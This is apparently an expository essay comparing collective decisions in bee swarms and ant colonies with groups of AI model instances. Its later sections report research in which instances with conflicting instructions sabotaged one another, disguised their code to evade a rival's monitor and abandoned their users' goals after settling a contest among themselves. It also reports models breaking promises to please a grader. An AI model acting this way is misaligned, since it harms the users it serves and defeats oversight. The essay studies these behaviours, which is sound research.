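Suppose T = 10 and k = 4. With 5 supporters, the chance of committing is 625 / (625 + 10,000), or about 6%. It is 50% with 10 supporters and about 94% with 20. If k were 1, the chances would be 33%, 50% and 67%, so members would often commit too early and often hold back too long.

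The steep rise makes small leads matter more. If k is still 4 and two sites have 3 and 2 supporters, the chances of committing to them are about 0.8% and 0.16%, so 50% more supporters makes commitment five times as likely. This advantage nearly disappears once both sites are well above the threshold. With 30 and 20 supporters, the chances are 99% and 94%, and the group is likely to commit to both sites at once. A quorum can therefore separate the options only if the best one reaches the threshold well before the others.

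Small chances also add up when members check repeatedly. A member that has a 6% chance of committing each time it finds 5 supporters has about a 45% chance of doing so at least once in ten checks. Raising k to 10 reduces this to about 1%. A group whose members respond gradually can thus commit below its nominal threshold if it waits long enough, as may have happened in the five-box trial.

### Speed against accuracy

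How high should a quorum be? The answer is easiest to calculate when members judge independently. Suppose 20 members each choose between a right option and a wrong one, and each has a probability of 0.2 of being wrong. The chance that at least 10 of them choose the wrong option is

Σ (from i = 10 to 20) C(20, i) · 0.2^i · 0.8^(20−i) ≈ 0.0026,

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to pick i members out of 20. The wrong option therefore reaches a quorum of 10 only about 0.26% of the time, although each member is wrong 20% of the time. In most of these cases the members split ten to ten, and the right option may get there first. If the group commits to whichever option reaches the quorum first, it makes the wrong choice about 0.16% of the time.

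A lower quorum needs fewer judgments but makes mistakes more likely:

| Quorum | Judgments needed | Chance that the wrong option gets there first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 0.16% |

Going from one judgment to a quorum of 5 removes nine tenths of the errors, and each further reduction takes more time. A quorum can also be too high to reach. If 18 of the 20 members had to agree, the group would choose the right option only about 21% of the time and would otherwise almost certainly not decide. All these figures assume that members judge independently, and they can be far too optimistic when members share a cause of error, as a later section shows.

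Real scouts also recruit one another, so support builds on itself. Golman, Hagmann and Miller (2015) modelled this with an urn scheme, in which earlier choices affect later ones until one option reaches a threshold. They found that such a process inherently trades speed against accuracy. In a more detailed bee simulation described in the American Scientist article, swarms with a low quorum chose quickly but often wrongly, and raising the quorum made them slower and more accurate. A quorum of about 15 to 20 bees at a site gave a good balance, close to the 10 to 20 at which real scouts begin to prepare the swarm for flight.

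In that simulation, the quorum worked well only if scouts lost interest in their sites at a suitable rate. A real scout shortens her dance by about 15 circuits each time she returns to the cluster. A scout that begins with 90 circuits for an excellent site performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while one that begins with 30 for a mediocre site performs 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in first dances becomes a sevenfold difference in total circuits, which helps the better site reach the quorum first. When dances faded more slowly than this in the simulation, several sites reached a quorum quickly and the swarm split, and when they faded faster, the swarm struggled to reach a quorum at any site.

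Real swarms usually do well under these rules. Seeley and his colleagues gave five swarms a choice between four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box, which suits a colony better. Scouts never found the large box first, but four of the five swarms chose it.

Ants adjust the balance between speed and accuracy when circumstances change. Franks and colleagues (2003), in *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making*, compared rock ant colonies moving in mild and harsh conditions. In harsh conditions the colonies chose faster but were less discriminating. They had found all the available nests before they began to move, so their mistakes came from poor judgment rather than a failure to search. The ants had lowered their quorum, which made the colony's choice depend more on individual opinions.

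Besides lowering the quorum, a colony can hurry by searching for and accepting new nests more readily. *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making* (Pratt and Sumpter, 2006) compared acorn ant colonies escaping a destroyed nest with colonies that had an intact nest but could move to a better one. Both groups followed the same basic procedure, but the ants adjusted how readily they searched and accepted, so colonies in a crisis moved quickly and those with time to spare chose more carefully.

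The trade-off applies when a group starts deciding with no information. *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering* found that house-hunting ants can decide faster, choose more accurately and stay together better if they gather information before they have to move. An overseer who required several AI instances to approve an action would also have to choose how many, and might be able to prepare some of the judgments in advance.

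### A heat threshold that changes with colony size

In the examples so far, scouts respond to a number of nestmates that an observer can count. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) found a threshold that is harder to locate in any one ant. They used clonal raider ants, which reproduce without mating. All the workers came from the same clonal line and were about the same age, so they had nearly identical genes and upbringing.

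The ants lived on a plaster floor, which Gal and Kronauer heated evenly from 26 °C to a higher temperature for 15 minutes every two hours. If the floor got hot enough, the colony became agitated and then left its nest together in a column. Gal and Kronauer counted this as an evacuation if at least 90% of the ants were outside at once for 30 seconds. They chose the 90% threshold themselves, and the ants may not detect it as a quorum. The main result held when they varied the threshold.

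Colonies of 36 workers had an even chance of evacuating at 34.12 °C, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.3 to 34.8 °C. The ants influenced one another's decisions. At 33 °C, which did not reliably cause an evacuation, either most of the colony left or most of it stayed. The average correlation between two ants' decisions was 0.424, and there was no similar correlation when the records were shuffled to remove any influence between ants. At 40 °C the ants also coordinated when they left and in which direction.

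Gal and Kronauer then tested three colonies at each of five sizes, from 10 to 200 ants. Larger colonies had higher thresholds. Colonies of about 200 left at around 36 °C, according to *Ant colonies behave like neural networks when making decisions*.

This was surprising because two familiar explanations of group sensing predict otherwise. If ants pooled noisy estimates of the temperature, a larger colony should respond more consistently but have the same threshold. If the colony relied on whichever ant noticed danger first, a larger colony should leave sooner, because more ants could notice it.

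The timing suggests what happens instead. In the first one to three minutes, individual ants respond to the heat, and at intermediate temperatures about half become active. Over the next five to ten minutes they influence one another until nearly all are active or nearly all are calm. Gal and Kronauer's model treats these as separate stages. In the second stage, active ants excite the others with a total strength J_p·m, where m is the fraction that is active, and calm ants restrain them with strength N·J_r·(1 − m), where N is the size of the colony. The two forces balance at

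m_c = N·J_r / (J_p + N·J_r).

If more than this fraction becomes active in the first stage, the whole colony leaves. If fewer do, it stays.

Some invented numbers show the effect of colony size. If J_p is 50 times J_r, the critical fraction is 17% in a colony of 10, 50% in a colony of 50 and 80% in a colony of 200. If individual ants' thresholds average 34 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C in all three colonies, the colonies would evacuate at about 32.5, 34 and 35.3 °C.

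The result depends on restraint growing faster with colony size than excitement does. If both grew at the same rate, the model would give the same threshold at every size. Gal and Kronauer suggest that calm ants might release a chemical that accumulates as their number rises, while excitement spreads by touch, and an ant can touch only a limited number of others at once, even in a crowded nest. This mechanism is possible, but the experiment doesn't identify such a chemical or show that real ants restrain each other this way.

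The model also relies on differences between the ants. Even clones of the same age vary in how much heat they tolerate, and the colony's threshold can move only within that range. If every ant had the same threshold and responded without error, all of them would become active at the same temperature, and colony size would make no difference.

### Whether a group threshold is a goal

The evacuation threshold belongs to the group in the sense that finding it requires knowing the colony's size and how its members interact, as well as how a single ant behaves. But the threshold is a condition for acting, not a group goal, which is an outcome that the group brings about and works to restore. Colonies of 10 and 200 ants might both be trying to escape dangerous heat and differ only in how much heat they tolerate before leaving. Gal and Kronauer tested no colony smaller than 10, but a lone ant probably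 also leaves ground that is too hot. If it does, the individual ants would hold the goal, and the group would determine only when they act on it.

The experiment also couldn't show whether the colony's goal was to escape the heat. The whole floor warmed evenly, so there was nowhere cooler to go, and the ants kept moving until the heating stopped. A better test would leave one corner cool, see whether colonies end up there from different starting points, then heat that corner and cool another. If the colony moved to the new cool corner, escaping the heat would pass the behavioural test. To call it a group goal, we would still need to show that a lone ant does not do the same.

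House-hunting provides better evidence of restoration. The swarm that split in the air gathered again, continued to recruit and reached a box at the second attempt. The scouts had reached a quorum before both flights, so the quorum cannot have been what the bees were restoring. Living together in one cavity is more plausible. The swarm may have regrouped partly because workers return to the cluster when their queen doesn't come with them, which each bee can do for herself. But that habit would only keep the swarm together on its branch. To get it into a suitable cavity, the scouts also had to recruit one another and build up a quorum again.

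## Why a colony's choices serve the colony, and what shapes AI instances instead

A scout bee helps find a home where she will almost certainly never have offspring. About 99.9% of honeybee workers do not try to lay eggs, according to the University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*. Natural selection normally favours traits that help their bearers reproduce, so biologists had to explain how it could produce workers that spend their lives serving the colony. Their explanation also accounts for where a colony's goals come from, and it depends on conditions that copies of an AI model appear to meet even better than bees do.

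### Hamilton's rule

An animal can pass on its genes by helping its relatives, because they carry many of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this pays. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative spreads if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. Relatedness measures how much likelier the relative is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. In most animals it is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. For clones it is 1.

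Suppose a bird gives up two chicks so that her sister can raise five more. If they are full sisters, rb is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so the gene for helping spreads. If they are half-sisters, rb is only 1.25 and the gene dies out. Between clones, rb is 5, and the gene spreads whenever the relative gains more than the helper loses. The bird doesn't have to calculate this, since the rule only describes which genes become more common.

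Biologists call the quantity behind this rule inclusive fitness. It counts an animal's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with the effects on each relative weighted by how closely the two are related. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, argues that inclusive fitness gives a deeper understanding of what adaptations are for, including those of social insects.

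### When a whole group has a purpose

Hamilton's rule explains why individuals help each other, but a group of helpful individuals need not be designed for anything as a group. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* separates selection, which changes how common genes are, from purpose, which appears in the things those genes build, usually whole organisms. Biologists have long compared insect colonies to organisms too. As *Revising the Superorganism* recounts, they pointed out that a colony persists as a unit, develops and, in some species, reproduces as a whole.

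Biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent choosing the strategy that maximises its fitness. In 2009, Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen worked out mathematically when a group can be treated the same way. They found that it can if its members are clones, or if something completely suppresses competition within the group.

An example shows why either condition is enough. Suppose ten animals living together have ten offspring each, 100 in total. If one of them carries a gene for cheating, she has 15 offspring but disrupts the group so much that the total falls to 90.

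- If the animals are unrelated and nothing restrains the cheat, she has 15 offspring where she would have had 10, and cheating spreads although the group loses by it.
- If all ten are clones, it makes no difference to their shared genes which of them reproduces. Those genes end up in 90 offspring where there could have been 100, so selection works against cheating.
- If the others can hold every member to an equal share, the cheat has 9 offspring where she would have had 10, and selection again works against cheating.

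Under either condition, a member's genes can gain only if the group's total rises, so selection shapes the members as though the group were trying to raise it. Gardner and Grafen thought such groups arise only in rather special circumstances. They also argued that policing, in which members stop one another from cheating, is not an adaptation of the group, because it evolves while the members' interests still conflict.

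The clonal raider ants in the heat experiment nearly meet the clonality condition. Honeybees are far from meeting it, because a queen mates with 10 to 20 males and most of her workers are only half-sisters. A honeybee colony can therefore resemble an organism only if its members suppress a good deal of conflict.

### How honeybees police one another

The main conflict is over who produces the males. A male bee develops from an unfertilised egg, so a worker can have sons even though she cannot mate. *Worker policing in the honeybee* (Ratnieks and Visscher, 1989) gives a worker's relatedness as 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. On these figures alone, each worker would do better to lay her own eggs.

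She would not do better if her sisters laid them. When the queen has mated with n unrelated males, a worker's average relatedness to her sisters' sons is

1/8 + 1/(4n).

If the workers all have one father, a worker's relatedness to her nephews is 0.375, so she is more closely related to them than to her brothers. With two fathers, she is equally related to both, at 0.25. With ten fathers, her relatedness to nephews is only 0.15. A honeybee worker would therefore gain from preventing other workers from having sons, though she would also gain from having her own. If every worker stops the others, few succeed in having sons, and nearly all the males are sons of the queen.

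Ratnieks and Visscher tested this idea and found that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by workers. Many experiments on policing use eggs from colonies that have lost their queen, so they don't directly show how often bees destroy eggs laid by their own nestmates. Counts from undisturbed colonies suggest they do so very often. Workers lay about 7% of the male eggs in a colony with a queen, but only about 0.1% of the adult males are workers' sons. If these figures are right, a worker's egg is about 75 times less likely than a queen's to produce an adult male. Workers' share of the males can rise to about 6% while colonies are swarming, so the suppression is not complete.

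Policing may discourage workers from laying eggs, as well as destroying the eggs they lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed more of the workers' eggs. In colonies with a queen, workers showed more restraint where they were less closely related, because policing was most effective there. This is the opposite of what relatedness alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, where little policing remains, closer relatives showed more restraint. Ten species are a small sample, and a comparison between species cannot rule out other differences, but it suggests that much of the workers' apparent selflessness is enforced.

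Policing over eggs also helps explain why scouts choose nests reliably. A scout that persuades the swarm to move into a poor cavity gains nothing, because her genes will reach the next generation almost entirely through the colony. Scouts make mistakes, but they have no rival interests to advance by exaggerating. The house-hunting models in the previous sections depend on this, because in them each scout dances according to her real assessment.

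### Why identical copies can have opposite goals

Copies of an AI model have the same weights, but that does not guarantee that they share goals. Animal clones have a common interest because of how selection acts on genes. A gene benefits equally from any clone's offspring, and over many generations this favours animals that help their clones reproduce. AI instances do not reproduce, and having the same weights does not make one instance's success count as another's, so training would have to produce that effect.

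Two copies of the same program can have opposite goals. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each copy tries to beat the other. The program has a single procedure for finding moves that help "my side", and the input determines whether that side is White or Black. A language model trained to follow instructions works the same way. Two instances may both be strongly disposed to finish the task in their instructions, but they will pursue different ends if the instructions differ.

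The weights have more influence over an instance's goal when the instructions leave that goal open. When Anthropic asked a swarm of instances to work together but each build something impressive, more than half chose to write either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that could compile its own code, though nobody had suggested these projects. Instances in a writing workshop, given no guidance about subject matter, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

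### Three instances and three programming languages

Anthropic tested what happens when copies of a model receive incompatible instructions, after seeing similar behaviour in real deployments. In each four-hour run, three instances of one model had access to the same server, which held an application's Python back end. Anthropic told each instance to rewrite the back end in a different language. None of them knew at first that the others existed.

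Each instance soon found that its work kept disappearing. With every model tested, the instances quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for competing processes and shut them down. Some disguised their code as a rival's. One Opus 4.6 instance planned to make its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript instance's monitoring program would leave it alone.

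Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. It classified a conflict as ending by force if one instance locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

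Runs that ended in a truce were not always peaceful. Instances of the Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some runs they reversed a victory by force to reach an agreement. In many of the successful runs, instances cleaned up their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to intervene. An Opus 4.8 instance wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

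In each run, all three instances had the same weights, but they fought because their instructions conflicted. When a different model was given the same instructions, the usual outcome changed. Shared weights therefore did not give the instances a shared goal, but the weights did affect how they dealt with having different goals. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others might be trying to do. If so, having the same weights did not help them see that the others might be in the same position.

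All the models in the experiment were versions of Claude, and every run used three instances of the same one, so we can't tell whether copies treat each other better or worse than they would treat a different model. A useful follow-up would give all three instances the same target language, since any remaining sabotage would have to come from something other than conflicting instructions.

The fighting also shows why restoration alone is not enough to identify a group goal. The instances kept restoring the program after each disturbance, but each restored its own version. The resulting deadlock was a side effect of three individual goals.

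In several runs with Mythos 5, the instances did settle on a common goal. They agreed to a contest that the fastest version of the application would win. The Rust instance expected to do well on speed, and it reminded itself in its reasoning not to be seen as "metric shopping", or choosing the measure that suited it. After it won, the Go and TypeScript instances handed over the code and gave up on what their users had asked for.

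This ended the conflict, and at most one of the three could have succeeded anyway. But the losing instances were acting on behalf of their users, or principals, none of whom had agreed to the contest. Stopping to ask a human would have left the decision with the principals. An instance that instead accepts the result of a contest in effect replaces its principal's goal with one that the instances settled among themselves. Anthropic could have tested whether the result had become a group goal by restoring the Python version afterwards and watching whether the losers helped to bring back the Rust version.

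### How training spreads habits it does not reward

Instructions set much of what an instance pursues, while training shapes how it goes about it. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training then updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may depend only on whether an answer is correct, but the update also reinforces whatever else correct answers tend to have in common.

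Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that this process obeys an equation from evolutionary biology. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In training, the "population" is the set of answers a model might give. If s is the amount of a trait in an answer and ω is the factor by which an update changes that answer's probability, the average level T of the trait changes by

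ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to become more likely. For example, suppose that 40% of a model's answers agree with the user. An update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.15 on average, because more of them are correct, and multiplies the probability of the rest by 0.9. The share that agrees rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 46%, although the grader never looked for agreement. (The full equation has a second term, for cases in which the same answer comes to have a different amount of the trait. It is zero for traits that can be read from the answer itself.)

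Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer for each question. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. After 100 updates, models whose suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The habit probably spread because following a suggestion that is right half the time is better than guessing among four options. The equation closely matched the habit's growth. This is one habit in one very small model, but the equation holds for any update to any model, provided the update only makes existing answers more or less likely.

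The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment might have a similar origin. A model that trains alone on programming tasks will often run into stuck processes and locked files, and clearing them helps it finish. If it learns to clear every obstacle, it may also clear another instance's work when that is in the way. This is only a conjecture, but developers could test it by running the experiment on versions of the model saved at different stages of solitary training. If the conjecture is right, later versions should be more prone to sabotage.

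### Rewards for team results

An instance that trains alone, or with others but for its own score, has no reason to learn to help other instances when doing so hurts its own results. A reward for team results would change this. Suppose three instances each have a task, and one of them can stop to fix a problem for the other two. This lowers its own chance of success by 20 percentage points and raises each of theirs by 15. Training discourages the help if the instance is scored on its own task, but encourages it if the instance is scored on the team's average, which rises by (−20 + 15 + 15) / 3, or about 3 points.

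More generally, suppose an instance's reward is its own result plus w times the results of the others. Training then favours an action that costs its own task c and benefits the others' tasks by a total of b whenever

wb > c.

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, except that the developer chooses a weight, w, that takes the place of relatedness. In the example, w would have to exceed 20/30, or two thirds. Having the same model parameters does not raise w, so three copies of a model with w = 0 have no more reason to help each other than three different models would. Different models could learn to cooperate closely if they trained together with w = 1.

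A team reward reinforces whatever each member did when the team succeeded, even if that member contributed nothing. It can also weaken an instance's loyalty to its principal. If the three instances in the migration experiment had trained for a reward that required only one working application, they would have learned to settle on a language quickly, and the reward would not have penalised two of them for abandoning their users' instructions. Training for cooperation would have made the outcome of the Mythos 5 contests more common.

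### Seeking the grader's approval

Training can also give every copy a goal that no operator wrote into its instructions. One candidate is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and aims for that. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took a saved version of a model and further trained two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. They then gave both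 copies a programming task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and found that late in the process the model's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded. The late copy given documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy given documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Without any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as the copy told that the grader rewards finishing the task, so most of its gap came from the documents about honesty.

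The same trend appeared in choices of programming style, where neither option is dishonest. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or company leaders. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders. The model therefore seems to have been growing more responsive to graders in particular. These versions were not the o3 that OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

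If a model is a reward-seeker, all its instances are likely to seek reward, and a tester could discover this from a single instance. But the effect on the group would depend on how the grading works. Instances that expect separate grades have a reason to compete whenever one can pass at another's expense. If they expect a joint grade, or can all learn something about the same grader, they have a reason to work together. A later section covers instances that sacrificed their own runs to gain information for others, which wanting a good grade for themselves would not explain.

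### Habits that carry over from one task to another

A habit that helps with one kind of task may spread to many others. To study when this happens, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

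*Physics of RL* uses a simpler model to explain why variety might have this effect. In each training environment, the expected reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·b,

where p is the chance that the AI reasons about how it will be graded, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If a is greater than b, training raises p. But training also improves the specific skills, which raises b. If p starts out very small, b may catch up with a before the habit has had time to spread.

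Reasoning about graders may be useful in every training environment, so practice in one strengthens it in the others. By contrast, knowing how to fix one kind of bug is useful only where that bug occurs. Each additional environment therefore speeds up learning of the general habit much more than learning of any specific skill. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to overtake the specific skills. This assumes that the general habit transfers well and the specific skills hardly transfer at all, which may not be true of real models.

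The same reasoning applies to other general habits, including helpful ones. An instance that always checks whether someone else is using a file before changing it would avoid trouble in many environments. But this habit would spread only if the environments contained other instances and the reward reflected the trouble avoided. Varied tasks give an instance no practice at this if it does them all alone.

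### Selection among whole models

Selection also acts on whole AI models, because companies keep and copy models that perform well and retire those that don't. This is the closest thing AI instances have to competition between colonies. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats all the copies of an agent as a lineage and examines which behaviour would make it grow fastest over many generations.

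In one example, an assistant must decide whether to send or withhold a document. All the copies follow the same policy and face the same situation at the same time, but individual copies may choose differently. If every copy chooses the action that people turn out not to reward, none survive. Having thousands of copies gives no protection, because they all face the same risk.

Suppose that sending is right in 70% of generations and withholding in 30%, and that only the copies that chose correctly are kept and multiplied. A single copy has the best chance of surviving if it always sends. But a lineage that always sends will die out the first time that withholding is right. If a fraction f of the copies send, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

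0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 0.7. The lineage does best if 30% of its copies withhold the document, although each of those copies lowers its own chance of surviving. This kind of selection could therefore produce a division of behaviour that serves the lineage at the expense of some of its members, much as selection on colonies produces workers that do not reproduce.

The result depends on all the copies succeeding or failing together. If the right choice varied independently from copy to copy, about 70% of the copies that sent the document would survive in every generation, and always sending would be best for both the lineage and each copy. A company that judges a model by its average record over many unrelated tasks is closer to this independent case. It would select for whatever each instance does best on its own, without particularly pushing instances to serve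 a common end.

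## How conformity gives identical instances a group preference

Instances with the same weights and instructions can form a group with a preference that none of them shows alone. This requires only that each instance tends to follow what others have chosen. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with choices that have no correct answer, such as which of two words to use, so any preference the group develops must come from the instances and how they interact.

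### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, pairs of players try to pick the same word without consulting each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 instances play it. At each step, two randomly paired instances each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each instance could see its last five games. Its instructions did not mention a wider group, and it earned points only for agreeing with its current partner.

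The groups nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and somewhat longer for the older Llama 2 70B. Groups of 200 also agreed. When a letter gains a small lead by chance, it enters more instances' records, so more of them choose it and it matches more often. Similarly, a chance lead among dancing bees attracts more recruits.

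Some letters won far more often than others, though each would have won equally often if the winner depended on luck alone. The favourites differed between models. The experimenters shuffled the list for every choice, so its order cannot explain this. Sometimes the instances' individual bias explains it. Given the whole alphabet, instances overwhelmingly choose A in their first game, and groups settle on A. But when the list was ten letters without A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 instances showed no significant bias in their first choices, and their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

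Ashery and colleagues traced where such a preference comes from in a simpler game, in which instances of Llama 3.1 70B chose between two letters, Q and M. Instances with no record of earlier games chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one game, instances almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and overall they still chose M close to half the time.

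A difference between the letters appeared in the third game. An instance that had failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An instance that had failed by playing Q first and then M chose Q next only 45% of the time, though this figure would also have been 85% if the model treated the letters alike. Across the most likely records, the share choosing M rose to 56%. M then appeared in more matches, which made instances choose it more often, until the whole group used it.

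The preference for M therefore depends on how the weights make a single instance respond to certain records. But an instance gets such a record only by playing with others, so testing its first choice would not reveal the preference.

Another result suggests that agreement on M is a group goal in the behavioural sense, though a trivial one. When the experimenters started a Llama 3.1 group with records that contained only Q, the group switched to M without any outside push. The group therefore reached M both from a neutral start and from full agreement on Q, although an instance with no record showed no bias towards M. When left undisturbed, groups of the other three models kept whichever letter they already shared.

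### How interaction changes a bias

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to groups of many sizes. They used Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and replaced the letters with 11 pairs of words from a benchmark of social stereotypes. Because running thousands of instances for thousands of games would have been too expensive, they gave each model every possible record of up to five games, 1,365 in all, and stored its probability of choosing each word. Groups simulated from these probabilities closely matched groups of real instances in the cases they checked. A group's preference can therefore be calculated from tests on single instances, if the tests include the records a group would produce.

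In groups of 24, interaction changed the members' bias in three ways. The examples here occurred with both Llama and GPT-4o.

- **Amplification.** Single instances chose "Mexican" over "American" somewhat more often than not, and groups settled on it more often still.
- **Creation.** Single instances were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups tended to settle on "African".
- **Reversal.** Single instances preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups tended to settle on "gay".

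The reversal in Llama appeared only in groups of at least six. Someone who tested only single instances and groups of two to five would have predicted the wrong word for any larger group. Models whose instances behave alike can also form groups with different preferences. Instances of all four models had nearly the same bias between "her" and "his", yet QwQ-32B and Phi-4 groups tended towards "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups tended towards "his".

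Larger groups were more predictable. As Flint and colleagues increased the size of GPT-4o groups, the share that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100%. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two instances for one of Llama's word pairs to about 10,000 for one of QwQ-32B's. Large Llama groups, however, often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", and kept using both words.

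Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains why size matters. Each instance learns from words that others happened to pick, so early accidents spread. In a small group, a few accidents can decide the outcome. In a large group they mostly cancel out, while even a very weak bias pushes every exchange in the same direction. If speakers send one word at a time, the probability that the favoured word wins is approximately

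1 / (1 + e^(−Nε/α)),

where N is the size of the group, ε is a slight tilt in what speakers say, and α is how far a listener moves towards each word it hears. (Tanaka writes h for ε.)

Suppose ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2. An otherwise undecided speaker then picks the favoured word 50.25% of the time, a bias that would take well over 100,000 trials to detect reliably. But a group of 8 settles on the favoured word about 60% of the time, and a group of 100 does so over 99% of the time. Tanaka found the same pattern when GPT-4o instances chose between "Dog" and "Cat" as a label. Groups of 8 settled on different labels from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". The predicted effect of group size on the speed of agreement also held for Claude Haiku 4.5.

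A group's preference also depends on which instances meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored probabilities from the earlier study to simulate between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on different networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. When any agent could meet any other, groups of 1,000 chose "she" over "he" in 95% of runs, and larger groups always did. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. Passaro and colleagues changed only which agents could meet, so neither the agents' probabilities nor their number can explain this difference.

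### The rule behind each reply

Players in the naming game earn points for matching. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive and asked instances which of two opinions they supported. They used nine models: Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. The 100 pairs of opinions were mostly political, but some were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs".

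Each group had 50 instances. At every step, the program picked one at random and showed it a shuffled list of what the other 49 currently supported. The instance had to reply with one of the two opinions, written in square brackets. It kept no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its own previous answer.

If N_A of the N instances support opinion A and N_B support opinion B, the state of the group is

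m = (N_A − N_B) / N.

This runs from −1, when everyone supports B, through 0 for an even split, to 1, when everyone supports A. For almost every model and pair, one formula fitted the probability that an instance would choose A:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so P runs from 0 to 1. Conformity strength, β, sets how strongly an instance follows the majority. An instance with no bias that sees 60% of the others supporting A will choose A 50% of the time if β = 0, 60% if β = 1, 69% if β = 2 and 83% if β = 4. Bias, h, is the instance's own lean and works like extra support. A bias of 0.2 towards A has the same effect as 10% of the group moving from B to A.

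One of the pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups of Gemma 3 27B instances that started evenly split always moved towards "gender self-identification". When 70% of the instances started with "biological sex classification", some groups moved towards it and others moved away. When 90% did, nearly every group stayed with it, despite its members' bias towards the other opinion. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always returned to "renewable energy", whatever the starting split.

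### When a group gets stuck

The formula predicts which groups can stay on the side that their members' bias disfavours. Suppose that h is positive, so instances favour A. The group stops drifting when the share of instances that would choose A equals the share that already support it, which is (1 + m)/2. Setting P(m) equal to this share gives

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve tanh[β(m + h)] crosses the straight line m. Support for A grows where the curve is above the line and shrinks where it is below. If β is 1 or less, the curve is too shallow to cross the line more than once, and the group always ends up favouring A.

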